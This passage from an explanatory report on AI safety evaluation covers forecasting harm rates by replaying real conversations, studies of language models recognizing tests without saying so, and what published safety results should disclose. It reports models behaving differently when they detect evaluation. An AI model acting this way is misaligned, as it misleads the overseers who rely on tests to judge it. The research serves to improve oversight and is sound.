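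For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was surprisingly no better on average than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecast was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. Developers can't know in advance which rates will change, so the forecast is still useful as a warning.

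Replaying real conversations gives average rates for inputs close to those the model receives in real use, which most benchmarks and searches don't provide. It works poorly for rare harms. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so developers still need targeted searches. The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation, and the earlier model wrote the other replies, so the method could miss harm that builds up through the new model's own replies. However, preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

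Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on common kinds of misbehavior.

### Models that recognize tests

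Benchmarks and maps are both misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. The newest model in each commercial family was best at telling them apart, so the problem may grow.

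Replayed conversations are much harder to recognize as tests than traditional tests are. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.1 percent of replayed conversations and 5.4 percent of real ones. Obvious clues in the traditional tests included exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name.

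A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

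Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open models. The models' internal activations distinguished test prompts from real ones, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness. Some developers monitor how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests and in real use, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

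The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation sharply reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found that hypothetical framing lowered the rate of outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Test-like wording may therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is with users.

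Other results suggest smaller effects. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behavior so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. That study doesn't settle the matter, because models may also react to tests without mentioning them. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because of this concern.

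A map can mislead because some regions look more like tests than others. A region full of elaborate role-play may appear safe because the model recognizes the test, while a real user who wrote something similar would get a harmful reply. An analyst can check for this by placing the same request in a bare test prompt and in a replayed conversation, then comparing the query risks. Announcing the test, as *Value Leakage* does, is a weaker check because if the announcement changes nothing, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may already have recognized this test.

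### What a published map should report

Published safety results often lack basic information. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra did not even give the number of items in its internal hallucination test. A reader needs the following information to judge a map:

- The full standard for a harmful reply, with examples of borderline cases and how the analyst decided them.
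- The input distribution, including where the inputs came from, which ones a search produced and how they differ from what users send.
- The judge's error rates on replies from this model, for each region that the map compares.
- The number of replies per input and the temperature. Raw counts are better than percentages alone, because 0 harmful replies in 10 and 0 in 10,000 both appear as 0 percent.
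- The search budget, meaning how many inputs and replies the analyst tried, including in failed searches, and how much the results changed when the search was repeated.
- The regions that nobody tested, clearly separated from those that passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) itself warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.
- Any evidence that the model recognized the tests, and a comparison with replayed or real conversations if one exists.
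- The exact model version, test date, system prompt and safety filters. MLCommons does not let developers advertise an AILuminate result for a system whose weights, system prompt or safety features differ from those it tested. The same rule makes sense for maps, because a new system prompt changes every input on the map.
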